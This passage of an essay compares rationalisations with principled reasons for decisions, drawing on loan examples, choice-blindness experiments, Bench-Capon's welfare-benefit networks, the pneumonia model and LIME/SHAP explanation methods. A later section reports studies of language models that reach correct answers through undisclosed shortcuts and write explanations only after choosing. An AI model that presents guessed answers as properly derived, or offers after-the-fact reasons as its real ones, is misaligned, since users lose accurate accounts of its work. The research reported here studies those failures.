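| 6 | 80 | 16 | 20% | Accepted |
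| 7 | 45 | 9 | 20% | Accepted |
| 8 | 48 | 6 | 12.5% | Refused |

When applicant 1 asks why the network refused the application, a clerk opens the file, sees an income of 40 and writes "income too low". Nothing in that file contradicts this reason, but the network accepted applicant 2, who earns 36. Any minimum income that excludes applicant 1 also excludes applicant 2, and no minimum matches more than five of the eight decisions. A limit on debt alone does no better. Applicants 5 and 7 both owe 9, but the network refused one and accepted the other.

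An analyst who compares all eight decisions might notice that debt seems to matter in proportion to income. The rule "refuse if debt exceeds a quarter of income" matches seven of them. The exception is applicant 8, who owes the same as applicant 2 and earns 12 more. No rule based on these two figures could accept applicant 2 and refuse applicant 8 unless it treated a higher income as a reason to refuse. The network either made a mistake or responded to something not in the table, such as missed payments. The lender can't tell which from the rule, but now knows to check applicant 8's file.

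Then a ninth person applies, with an income of 55 and a debt of 11. The debt is a fifth of the income, so the analyst can predict, before anyone runs the network, that it will accept. The clerk can't make a prediction, because the clerk never specified what income was too low. The clerk can write "sufficient income" if the network accepts and "income too low" if it refuses.

### Five tests

The example suggests five tests for telling the two kinds of reason apart:

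1. Scope: does the reason apply beyond the case that prompted it? The clerk offered "income too low" for one applicant, while the quarter rule gives an answer for anyone with an income and a debt.
2. Consistency: do similar cases come out the same way? Applicant 2 contradicts the clerk's reason. The quarter rule has one misfit in eight.
3. Prediction: does the reason give an answer for a new case before anyone knows the output?
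4. Power to condemn a past decision: can the reason show that the network was wrong? The quarter rule counts against the refusal of applicant 8, whereas the clerk would have found something to say for any refusal.
5. Effect on later decisions: will future applicants get a different result because someone adopted the reason?

A reason can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the clerk set the minimum income at 41 and meant it for everyone. The reason would then have as much scope as the quarter rule. It would predict that the network will accept the ninth applicant, and it would imply that the decisions on applicants 2, 3 and 8 were mistakes. It would be a poor principle but no longer a rationalisation. The original reason was opportunistic because the clerk did not intend to apply it to applicant 2.

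The quarter rule, for its part, does not pass the fifth test until the lender feeds it back.

The fourth test is the easiest to cheat on, because an analyst can always add an exception for an awkward case. Sometimes the exception is justified. In reflective equilibrium, people may revise either the principle or the decision, and missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan. But the exception has to pass the same tests. If applicant 4 had missed as many payments and still got a loan, the "missed payments" exception would be a rationalisation added to the principle.

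### Counting the length of an account

One way to put a number on the difference is to count how much someone has to write down. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the account of some data that has the shortest total length:

total length = length of the principle + length of its exceptions

The unit is the bit, one choice between two options. Suppose every reason specifies one of four quantities, such as income or the debt-to-income ratio (2 bits), whether a high or low figure counts against the applicant (1 bit), and one of 16 possible cut-offs (4 bits). Each reason then takes 7 bits.

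| Account of the eight decisions | Calculation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One reason per case | 8 × 7 | 56 bits |
| The quarter rule and its exception | 7 for the rule, 4 for the number of exceptions, 3 to identify applicant 8 | 14 bits |
| A bare list of decisions | 8 × 1 | 8 bits |

The principle is a quarter as long as the eight separate reasons together. A clerk could shorten the list by giving several applicants the same reason, but each reuse commits the clerk to treating those applicants alike, which is a step towards a principle.

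The bare list is even shorter, a sign that eight decisions are too few to show that the network follows the quarter rule. Anyone free to choose the quantity and the cut-off can find a rule that matches many of them by luck. With 800 decisions and the same proportion of misfits, the list would take 800 bits, while the rule and its 100 exceptions would take about 450.

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) similarly compares knowing how to add with memorising a table of sums. The rule for addition covers infinitely many sums in very little space, but applying it takes effort, so it helps a cashier to memorise the common ones. A table of past loan decisions is also quick to consult, but it has no entry for the ninth applicant.

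A short account can be unfair. "Refuse everyone over 55" is no longer than the quarter rule, and it would have scored just as well if it had matched the network's decisions.

### How a reason can bind the person who gave it

A rationalisation can come to matter if the person who gave it later acts on it. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people often do. Peters imagines a recruiter who rejects an applicant, citing lack of work experience, and soon makes decisions that don't fit this reason. Other people would criticise the recruiter for being inconsistent rather than conclude that inexperience counts against only some applicants. Their criticism makes sense only if giving the reason committed the recruiter to following it. People expect such criticism, so they try to make their later decisions match the reasons they gave.

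Philosophers call this mindshaping. Someone who gives a reason is partly describing their own mind and partly committing to think and act in line with that reason. The recruiter's reason may therefore have played no part in the first rejection and still guide the next ten.

People who give a reason for a decision tend to act on that reason later, but Peters thinks that software for explaining neural networks has no such effect on the networks. Suppose age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated in a set of prison records. A network predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and a separate explanation program reports that it used age. An official who cited age would tend to give age some weight from then on, but the program has no influence on the network, so its report will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters adds that designers keep the two separate deliberately, because a complex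 network controlled by a simple explanation would lose the accuracy it was built for. People may nevertheless trust the program's reasons more than they should, since they are used to reasons from people who will try to act on them.

Some of the evidence that people stand by their reasons is indirect. Peters notes that accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare and infers that people mostly live up to what they say. But such accusations may be rare because hardly anyone can compare decisions. The older loan applicants with real debts, for example, could not compare theirs. Ethnicity could also continue to influence the official's decisions alongside the new attention to age.

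Following a reason in later decisions doesn't make it fit earlier ones, either. If the clerk starts refusing everyone who earns less than 41, "income too low" will be applied to every later applicant. It will still conflict with the acceptance of applicant 2, which shows that it was not the network's rule.

### Preferences after a swapped choice

Peters's more direct evidence comes from choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether people go on to prefer what they have defended. They repeated the experiment with 40 people, who chose between paired photographs of faces. Each person had to explain six choices, three of which the researchers had secretly swapped. The participants also rated the faces, then chose from all the pairs again with no swaps.

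Participants chose the same face as before in 93.3% of the normal trials but only 56.6% of the swapped ones. When they had noticed the swap, the figure was 82.5%. When they had not, it was 43.8%, so more than half the time they chose the face they had originally turned down. Part of this gap may arise because people notice a swap more easily when they have a strong preference.

Participants might have come to prefer a face because they had looked at it for longer. Johansson and colleagues checked this with another 40 people. Half did the swapped-choice task without rating the faces, and they repeated 83.3% of their normal choices and 61.6% of the swapped ones. The other half spent ten seconds looking at either the chosen or the rejected face, knowing which it was. They repeated 78.3% of their choices after looking at the rejected face and 88.3% after looking at the chosen one, a difference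 that could be due to chance. Longer viewing alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But everyone whose choices were swapped had also explained them, so the experiments could not separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of believing one had made the choice.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of accepting a false answer from the effect of explaining it. They asked 140 people in Sweden to mark on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political statements. A tablet then displayed four of the answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only confirmed the answers, and the other half also explained them. Participants could correct an answer at any point, but they let about half of the false ones stand. They rated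 the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 232 people.

| Answers that had crossed to the other side of the scale | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, false answers accepted | 73% | 41% |
| First experiment, unaltered answers | 11% | 12% |
| Second experiment, false answers accepted | 67% | 47% |
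| Second experiment, unaltered answers | 13% | 17% |

Giving reasons seemed to strengthen the effect. In the combined results, people who had only confirmed a false answer moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and those who had explained it moved about 30. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. Among people who accepted the false answer, talking for longer made no difference. This fits better with the idea that giving a reason is a commitment than with the idea that people gradually persuade themselves.

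However, this comparison covers only the false answers that people accepted. Participants who had to explain themselves corrected more of the false answers, by about ten percentage points in each experiment, so the accepted answers may not be comparable between the two groups. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference.

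The effect may also fade. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) asked 32 people in Singapore to choose one face from each of 20 pairs. Participants explained ten of their choices in writing, and the computer swapped the face in five of those. About six minutes later, they rated every face separately. They rated the face they had chosen above the one they had rejected by 0.91 standard deviations when they had explained a real choice, 0.68 when they had explained nothing and 0.38 after a swap. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect had disappeared, with differences of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.55 respectively.

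Taya and colleagues also suspected that the earlier work was flawed because Johansson's team always had people rate the supposedly chosen face first. The rating order cannot fully explain the shift in preference, which also occurred in the experiment without ratings. The results are more likely mixed because people have little reason to remember which stranger's face they preferred, while an opinion on school policy may come up again.

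Together, the studies show that people can adopt a position they were only led to defend, sometimes for at least a week, but not that they adopt the reason they gave for it. The man who said he liked earrings would have to choose other women with earrings before his remark counted as a principle. None of these experiments tested anything like that. They measured whether people gave the same answer about the same face or statement. Peters's recruiter has the harder task of applying a reason to new people.

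### Useful beliefs from habit and instinct

Cushman gives a more hopeful account of adopting reasons one never had. An infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. Suppose the infant then explains its movement by concluding that heights are dangerous. That explanation is false, but the belief about heights is true and will be useful where the instinct does not operate.

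Customs can work in the same way. In Fiji, taboos forbid pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, much of which is toxic. Most mothers follow the taboo because it is the custom. A mother who rationalises her behaviour might decide that the food is dangerous, then keep it away from her baby and from sick people too. Cushman calls this kind of rationalisation a useful fiction. In terms of the five tests, it has gained scope, because it applies to people the taboo did not cover, and it affects what she does next.

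This works because something has already shaped the behaviour towards good results. Evolution shaped the instinct, generations of mothers shaped the taboo, and reward shapes habits. Even then, the principle can be partly wrong. The taboo also covers some harmless related seafood, so a mother who believed that everything it forbids is toxic would be mistaken.

A network trained on whether past borrowers repaid has also adjusted to real outcomes. A reason that someone invents to explain its refusals could therefore capture something true about risk, even if it does not describe the network's calculation. This argument does not apply to a network trained on the decisions of prejudiced staff. Cushman claims only that rationalisation is useful on average, and some psychologists question the evidence that it happens as much as he assumes, as Stafford does in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon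 is exaggerated*.

### Language models and their earlier reasons

Peters's contrast between people and machines is less sharp for language models, because a model's reasons become part of the text that it uses to produce its next answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers 7. If the program always picks the most likely next word until that last question, every run reaches the question in the same state. If it then picks the answer partly at random, one run may give 7 and another 3, so the model had not settled on a number beforehand. Similarly, a model may compose an explanation for a choice only after it has written the choice, which would make the explanation a rationalisation.

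Those explanations can still affect a model's later answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen language models pick the better of two responses and give reasons, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false report in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. When Wu repeated the test with only the choice in the first answer, four models accepted the false report significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%, although one model accepted it less often. So for some models, writing down a reason helps keep later answers consistent with it.

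Models also treat their own answers differently from others'. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model was biased towards an earlier answer shown as its own. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the model changed its mind 33.2% of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it couldn't.

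This resembles a person standing by a reason, but the consistency is fragile. When Wu correctly told models what they had chosen and then pressed them to change, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. The effect also depends on the earlier text being in the model's context. A lender that starts a new conversation for each applicant gets no consistency from the reasons the model gave the previous applicant, unless it includes those reasons in the new prompt or retrains the model.

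The reasons people give for their choices aren't reliable either. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses, as companies do to train their models, and swapped some of their choices before asking for a justification. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. Anyone who draws principles from written justifications should check those principles against the decisions people made.

### Many principles fit the same decisions

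The eight loan decisions fit any debt limit from 20% to just under 30% of income, not just 25%. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 13 owes 26% of their income, so a 25% limit would exclude them but a 28% limit would not.

Goodman showed that the problem goes deeper. He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well but give different predictions for emeralds first examined after the date. A similar rule for loans would be "refuse the first eight applicants if their debt exceeds a quarter of their income, and refuse everyone after that if it does not". It matches the same seven decisions as the quarter rule, but it predicts that the network will refuse the ninth applicant.

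Goodman argued that whether this rule is longer depends on vocabulary. He introduced "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". More evidence does not settle the choice, since a rival rule can always switch just after the latest case. Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have long used in predictions, such as "green". Lenders have used debt relative to income in the same way.

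Description length still helps if the analyst fixes the vocabulary before seeing the decisions, because someone who can invent words afterwards can make any rule look short. Background knowledge also helps to narrow down the possible explanations. Cushman points out that a person who recoils from a snake could explain the recoil by a belief that snakes bite or by a belief that they shoot crossbows, but the second belief conflicts with what people know about animals. Similarly, a lending rule based on debt is more plausible than one based on an applicant's place in the queue, because only debt has an obvious connection with the ability to repay.

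A lender can also run experiments that are impossible with emeralds. It can submit an invented applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 13 and see which limit fits the network's answer. It can also take applicant 8's file and change one detail at a time. If the weights are fixed and the inputs don't include the applicant's number, the network cannot switch rules after the eighth person. The network could still behave differently for incomes above 80, which none of the eight applicants had, so the lender should test those too. The lender cannot test every combination, but it can rule out the rival rules that would matter most to real applicants.

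Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit both rules. Goodman's puzzle is about which rule to use for predictions, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that the person was following one rule rather than the other.

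One reply is that the person would have said 125 if someone had asked earlier. Kripke objected that people are also inclined to make mistakes, so what they would say does not settle what they should say if they are following their rule. The same objection applies to applicant 8. Engineers can establish that the network refuses that application every time they run it. But if the network's rule is whatever it outputs, the refusal is part of the rule, and no output could be an error.

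Somebody can call the refusal a mistake only by holding the network to a standard that its outputs alone do not supply. Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, suggested that people count as following a rule because they belong to a community whose members check and correct one another. A lender can do something similar by adopting the quarter rule, telling applicants about it and letting them object when the network departs from it. If Applicant 8 then objected, the lender would have to either grant the loan or name a further factor and apply it to everyone else.

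## Whether high accuracy shows that a network decides for sound reasons

A lender whose network refuses an applicant has no rulebook to check the refusal against. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit with its own rules, generating cases from them and training networks on the cases alone. He could then compare each network's rationale, meaning the conditions it responded to, with the correct one.

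The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant has to meet six conditions:

1. They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. They have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are the patient's spouse.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is staying there, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

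Twelve inputs describe these facts. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant inputs, for a total of 64, to see whether they would confuse the networks. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. For each condition, he designed 200 of the ineligible cases to fail it and set their remaining facts at random, so most of them failed several conditions at once.

He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers between input and output. They scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% on 2,000 new cases of the same kind.

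Bench-Capon then made up claimants aged 0 to 100 who met every condition except perhaps the one about age. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at pensionable age. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so a small child would have qualified for the benefit. The network with three hidden layers did respond to age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and the ages at which it accepted men and women differed by 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied the distance to the hospital, the outputs of all three networks stayed close to 1 for both kinds of patient.

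### How to score 99% with four conditions out of six

Suppose a network knows k of the conditions and assumes that everyone meets the rest. It catches every case designed to fail a condition it knows. It misses one of the others only if the claimant happens to meet all k known conditions. If each random fact has an even chance of meeting its condition, the expected number of misses among the 1,200 ineligible cases is:

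missed = (6 − k) × 200 × (1/2)ᵏ

| Conditions known | Ineligible cases missed | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

A 30-year-old claimant usually fails on something besides age, so the network can refuse the claim without considering age at all.

Bench-Capon tested this account with cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The scores fell to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half of these claimants were eligible, as in the training data, a network that approved everyone would have scored 50%, and one that had fully learned four conditions would have scored 83.3%. The networks had evidently not mastered the other four conditions either.

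He then retrained the networks on single-failure cases. The network with three hidden layers did not converge and never got much above 80%. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on new single-failure cases. His graphs now showed the correct five-year gap between men and women, although both qualified 15 years too early, and the output changed at about 40 miles instead of 50.

On the original kind of test, however, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% both before and after retraining, although its rationale had improved a great deal. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

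### Repeating the experiment with more data

The networks of 1993 were small and so was the training set. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software, using both 2,400 and 50,000 training cases. They also wrote separate tests for the age and distance conditions. These are the average results over 50 runs for the network with one hidden layer, where "mixed" cases may fail several conditions:

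| Training cases | Mixed test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 mixed | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

Approving everyone would have scored 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. Twenty times as much data therefore helped, but much less than choosing the right cases did. The networks with worse rationales did slightly better on the mixed test. A developer who compared the networks only on that test would have picked the wrong one at both sizes.

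The networks could learn the neglected conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit's conditions to age and distance, with no irrelevant inputs, networks learned both almost perfectly, even from mixed cases. With only two conditions, a claimant who failed one was much less likely to fail another.

Programs other than neural networks can have this problem too. *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, which reviews other work on the same benefit, describes a program that extracted readable rules from the cases. The program achieved high accuracy without any rule about contributions, but anyone who knew the conditions for the benefit could at least see from the rules that one was missing.

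Steging and colleagues also tested networks on a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for harm they have caused. Ten yes-or-no facts determine the answer, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about 35% of the possibilities, scored 97% to 98% on the full set. One condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, for example because it was their fault. On cases where the outcome depended only on this condition, the networks scored 91% to 94%, but the act was imputable in 87.5% of those cases, so a network that ignored the condition would have scored 87.5%. The researchers report that the network with three hidden layers wrongly predicted a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable. Its accuracy implies a figure nearer 68%, but on either figure it mostly ignored whether the person was responsible.

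### A method for testing a rationale

From these experiments the researchers developed a general procedure, which resembles the way programmers test one part of a program at a time:

1. Measure the network's ordinary accuracy, and continue if it is high enough.
2. With the help of someone who knows the subject, write test cases whose answers depend on a single condition.
3. See how the network does on them.
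4. If it does badly, retrain it on cases chosen to teach the neglected condition.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied all four steps to artificial cases about the right to a fair trial. A court finds a violation only if all five issues support that finding. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, networks scored 99.49 overall but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complicated issues. After retraining on cases in which only one issue did not support a violation, those scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and the overall score rose to 99.90. The method also helped when the training data were scarce, had gaps or contained a moderate number of errors.

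Standard explanation software was a less reliable check. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij used LIME and a similar program, SHAP, to estimate how much each input had contributed to the benefit decisions. For the network trained on 2,400 mixed cases, SHAP gave the type of patient and the distance little weight, which correctly suggested a fault. For the network trained on 50,000, it gave both a high weight, which suggested no fault. That network did use both inputs, but it combined them so badly that it scored only 64% on the distance test.

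### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why hospitals never used a neural network from the mid-1990s that rated asthmatics as low-risk pneumonia patients. On one set of patients, the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the data, had linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and the researchers reasoned that the network must have learned the same thing.

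The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they rejected the network because they did not know what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

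Their caution looks justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients. It again linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive treatment. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to the list and suggests that the old network had probably learned the same patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-learning system produced no rules about either.

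### Shortcuts in recent models

Researchers now call this shortcut learning. A model finds a pattern that accompanies the right answers in its data and uses it instead of the one the designers intended, as the classifier did when it recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the problem as well documented, and it has persisted as models have grown.

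*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that was trained to predict the paths of planets and did so accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the failure persisted with 20 billion training tokens (small units of data). The model's accurate predictions were therefore no evidence that it had found the law governing the planets' motion.

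In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in the solutions that eleven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, wrote for difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a correct answer as "hacked" if the model had replaced the essential step with guessing, a partial search or a formula it had not derived. By this standard, the share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems and 37.4% on the hardest set.

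These percentages are rough. A panel of language models judged the solutions, and in a sample that human experts had also labelled, it missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the panel found slightly fewer hacks than the experts did. But the experts considered about 35% of that sample hacked. With the same error rates, the panel would overcount hacks whenever the true rate was below about 30%, as it could be for several of the models tested.

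Some of the shortcuts are also sound reasons. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size, tried the primes nearby and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so multiplying the six primes together proves the answer correct.

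In their most informative experiment, three models were told not to use shortcuts and were allowed to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly gave up on problems they had previously answered using shortcuts, rather than solving them properly. On some easier competition problems, the same kind of instruction increased the number of sound solutions, so a model that takes a shortcut may still be able to solve the problem properly.

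Hacking became less common with each new version of GPT and Gemini that the researchers compared. Among versions of Claude Opus, it fell to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in the newest version tested.

### Would better tests be enough?

Someone who agrees with Hinton that regulators should judge networks by performance can accept all these results. On this view, the 99% scores came from a bad test, and Bench-Capon found the fault with a better one that also measured only performance. He learned little from the networks' raw weights, which did not show that a claimant's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant inputs. A regulator could require single-failure tests.

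Bench-Capon answers that he could write those tests only because he already knew the six conditions. Otherwise he would have had "no way of telling" that the networks had missed any. Someone who knows all the conditions also has little need for a network. Steging and colleagues concede that in their fair-trial experiment, a program that applied the rules directly would have been more accurate and easier to explain.

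The same difficulty affects tests for shortcuts in language models. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classifies reasoning as a shortcut if the answer passes when the model can exploit a hint or loophole but fails once researchers remove it. Researchers can only run this test if they already know about the hint or loophole.

This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but testers don't need to know everything. Someone who knew only that the benefit was for pensioners would think of trying a claimant aged 20. A computer could also vary each of the 64 inputs in turn, and then all 2,016 pairs, which would require no knowledge of the law. That would show that distance made no difference to the networks trained in 1993, although someone would still have to know that it should.

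People can also supply their knowledge a little at a time. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* describes another project, in which an expert looked at cases that a rule-learning program had got wrong and explained why. After six explanations, the program had a very accurate set of rules whose only flaw was a slightly wrong distance limit. The expert didn't have to list all the conditions in advance, but somebody had to know the right answers to those six cases. In the pneumonia project, the recorded outcomes were misleading, and despite the doctors' general knowledge, nobody found the problem with chest pain for about twenty years.

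Test cases can also differ from the cases a network meets in use. Bench-Capon suggested that people rarely claim a benefit they have no chance of getting, so real ineligible claimants might fail only one or two conditions. If so, a network trained on mixed cases would do much worse in use than its 99% accuracy in testing. And if people learned that the office never checked anyone's age, more people under 60 who met the other conditions would apply, and the unchanged network would become less accurate.

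Researchers can keep producing new tests when a formal rule fixes the answer. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) generates puzzles about witnesses who accuse one another of lying, in which the structure of the accusations determines whom to believe. Language models available in January 2025 often failed even short puzzles. Real disputes seldom have such a structure, so *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three senior law students grade models' written assessments of 22 human rights cases. Readers with legal training may spot a bad argument that no test-writer anticipated. But the students saw only the reasons the models presented, and the study deliberately ignored any earlier hidden reasoning, so a high grade would not show that those reasons decided the answer.

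## Whether explanations given afterwards match what the system did

The law students could tell whether a model's reasons were good, but not whether those reasons had determined its answer. That requires a different kind of test, which depends on where the reasons come from. Many networks output only a score or a label, so engineers use a second program to explain them. Language models can write their own explanations.

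### Explaining one output with LIME

LIME is the best-known program of this kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model. It needs no access to the weights, only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. To explain one output, the program:

1. describes the case by features that people can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image
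2. creates altered versions of the case by removing some of those features at random
3. runs the original model on each version
4. gives more weight to the versions closest to the original case
5. fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and reports the weight of each feature

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

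Here f is the original model, x is the case, z is an altered version of it, and z′ lists which features z still has. L is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, weighted by how close z is to x. Ω(g) penalises complexity, which in practice limits how many features g can use. Closeness is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

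Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone it scores above 0.5, and it refuses an applicant who has large debts and a record of missed payments. Two features allow only four versions of the file, so LIME can try them all. Suppose also that σ makes the weight 0.5 after one change and 0.25 after two:

| Version of the file | Weight | Network's score | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and missed payments (the real file) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
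| Debts only | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Missed payments only | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The best-fitting sum starts at 0.04 and adds 0.49 for debts and 0.33 for missed payments. It correctly shows that both facts counted against the applicant and that the debts counted for more. But it gives someone with only the debts a score of 0.53, which would mean a refusal, although the network would accept that person. The network reacts especially strongly to the combination of debts and missed payments, and a sum of separate effects cannot represent that.

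The explanation also depends on σ. If σ were so small that the more distant versions hardly counted, the sum would add about 0.61 for debts and 0.45 for missed payments. Nothing about the network determines which σ is right. Real cases also have many more features, so LIME can try only a random sample of the possible versions. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats it as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

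### What LIME has found

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough for them to know which features mattered. The models sorted reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative, using at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME identified more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that it can find the reasons a model used, but a neural network may behave much less simply, even across very similar cases. LIME can estimate how well its own simple model matches the network, which gives the user some warning when the match is poor. There are also reasons it cannot express. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why.

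LIME was more useful on a kernel machine that sorted online posts by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. The classifier labelled about 94% of test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up data scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

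The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them came from the same research. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

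An approximate explanation can evidently help people notice that a classifier relied on a bad reason they would otherwise have missed. In these examples, however, the bad reason was easy to recognise, and people could confirm their suspicion by testing the classifier on other data. A rejected applicant usually cannot run such tests and has only the explanation to go on.

### Feature scores that are no better than guessing

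SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular alternatives to LIME, also give each feature a score. Both compare a case with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. Both are "complete", which means that the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output for the baseline. They are also "linear", so if a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with both properties can fail to do better than guessing at some of the questions people most want to answer, although many researchers have considered these properties a guarantee of quality.

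Even when a network has only one input, that input's attribution score may not show how a small change in it would affect the output. Suppose two networks judge applicants by income alone. Each gives an applicant who earns 50 an approval score of 0.6, and each has an average output of 0.4. Under completeness, income's attribution score must be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both. But near an income of 50, the first network's output rises with income and the second's falls, so the applicant cannot tell from the 0.2 whether a small pay rise would help.

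The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to guess whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases. Let p be their chance of guessing correctly for the hardest network whose output rises, and q their chance for the hardest network whose output falls. Then:

p + q ≤ 1

Ignoring the score and flipping a coin gives p = q = 0.5, which is already as good as the theorem allows. The result holds for any family of models that includes certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

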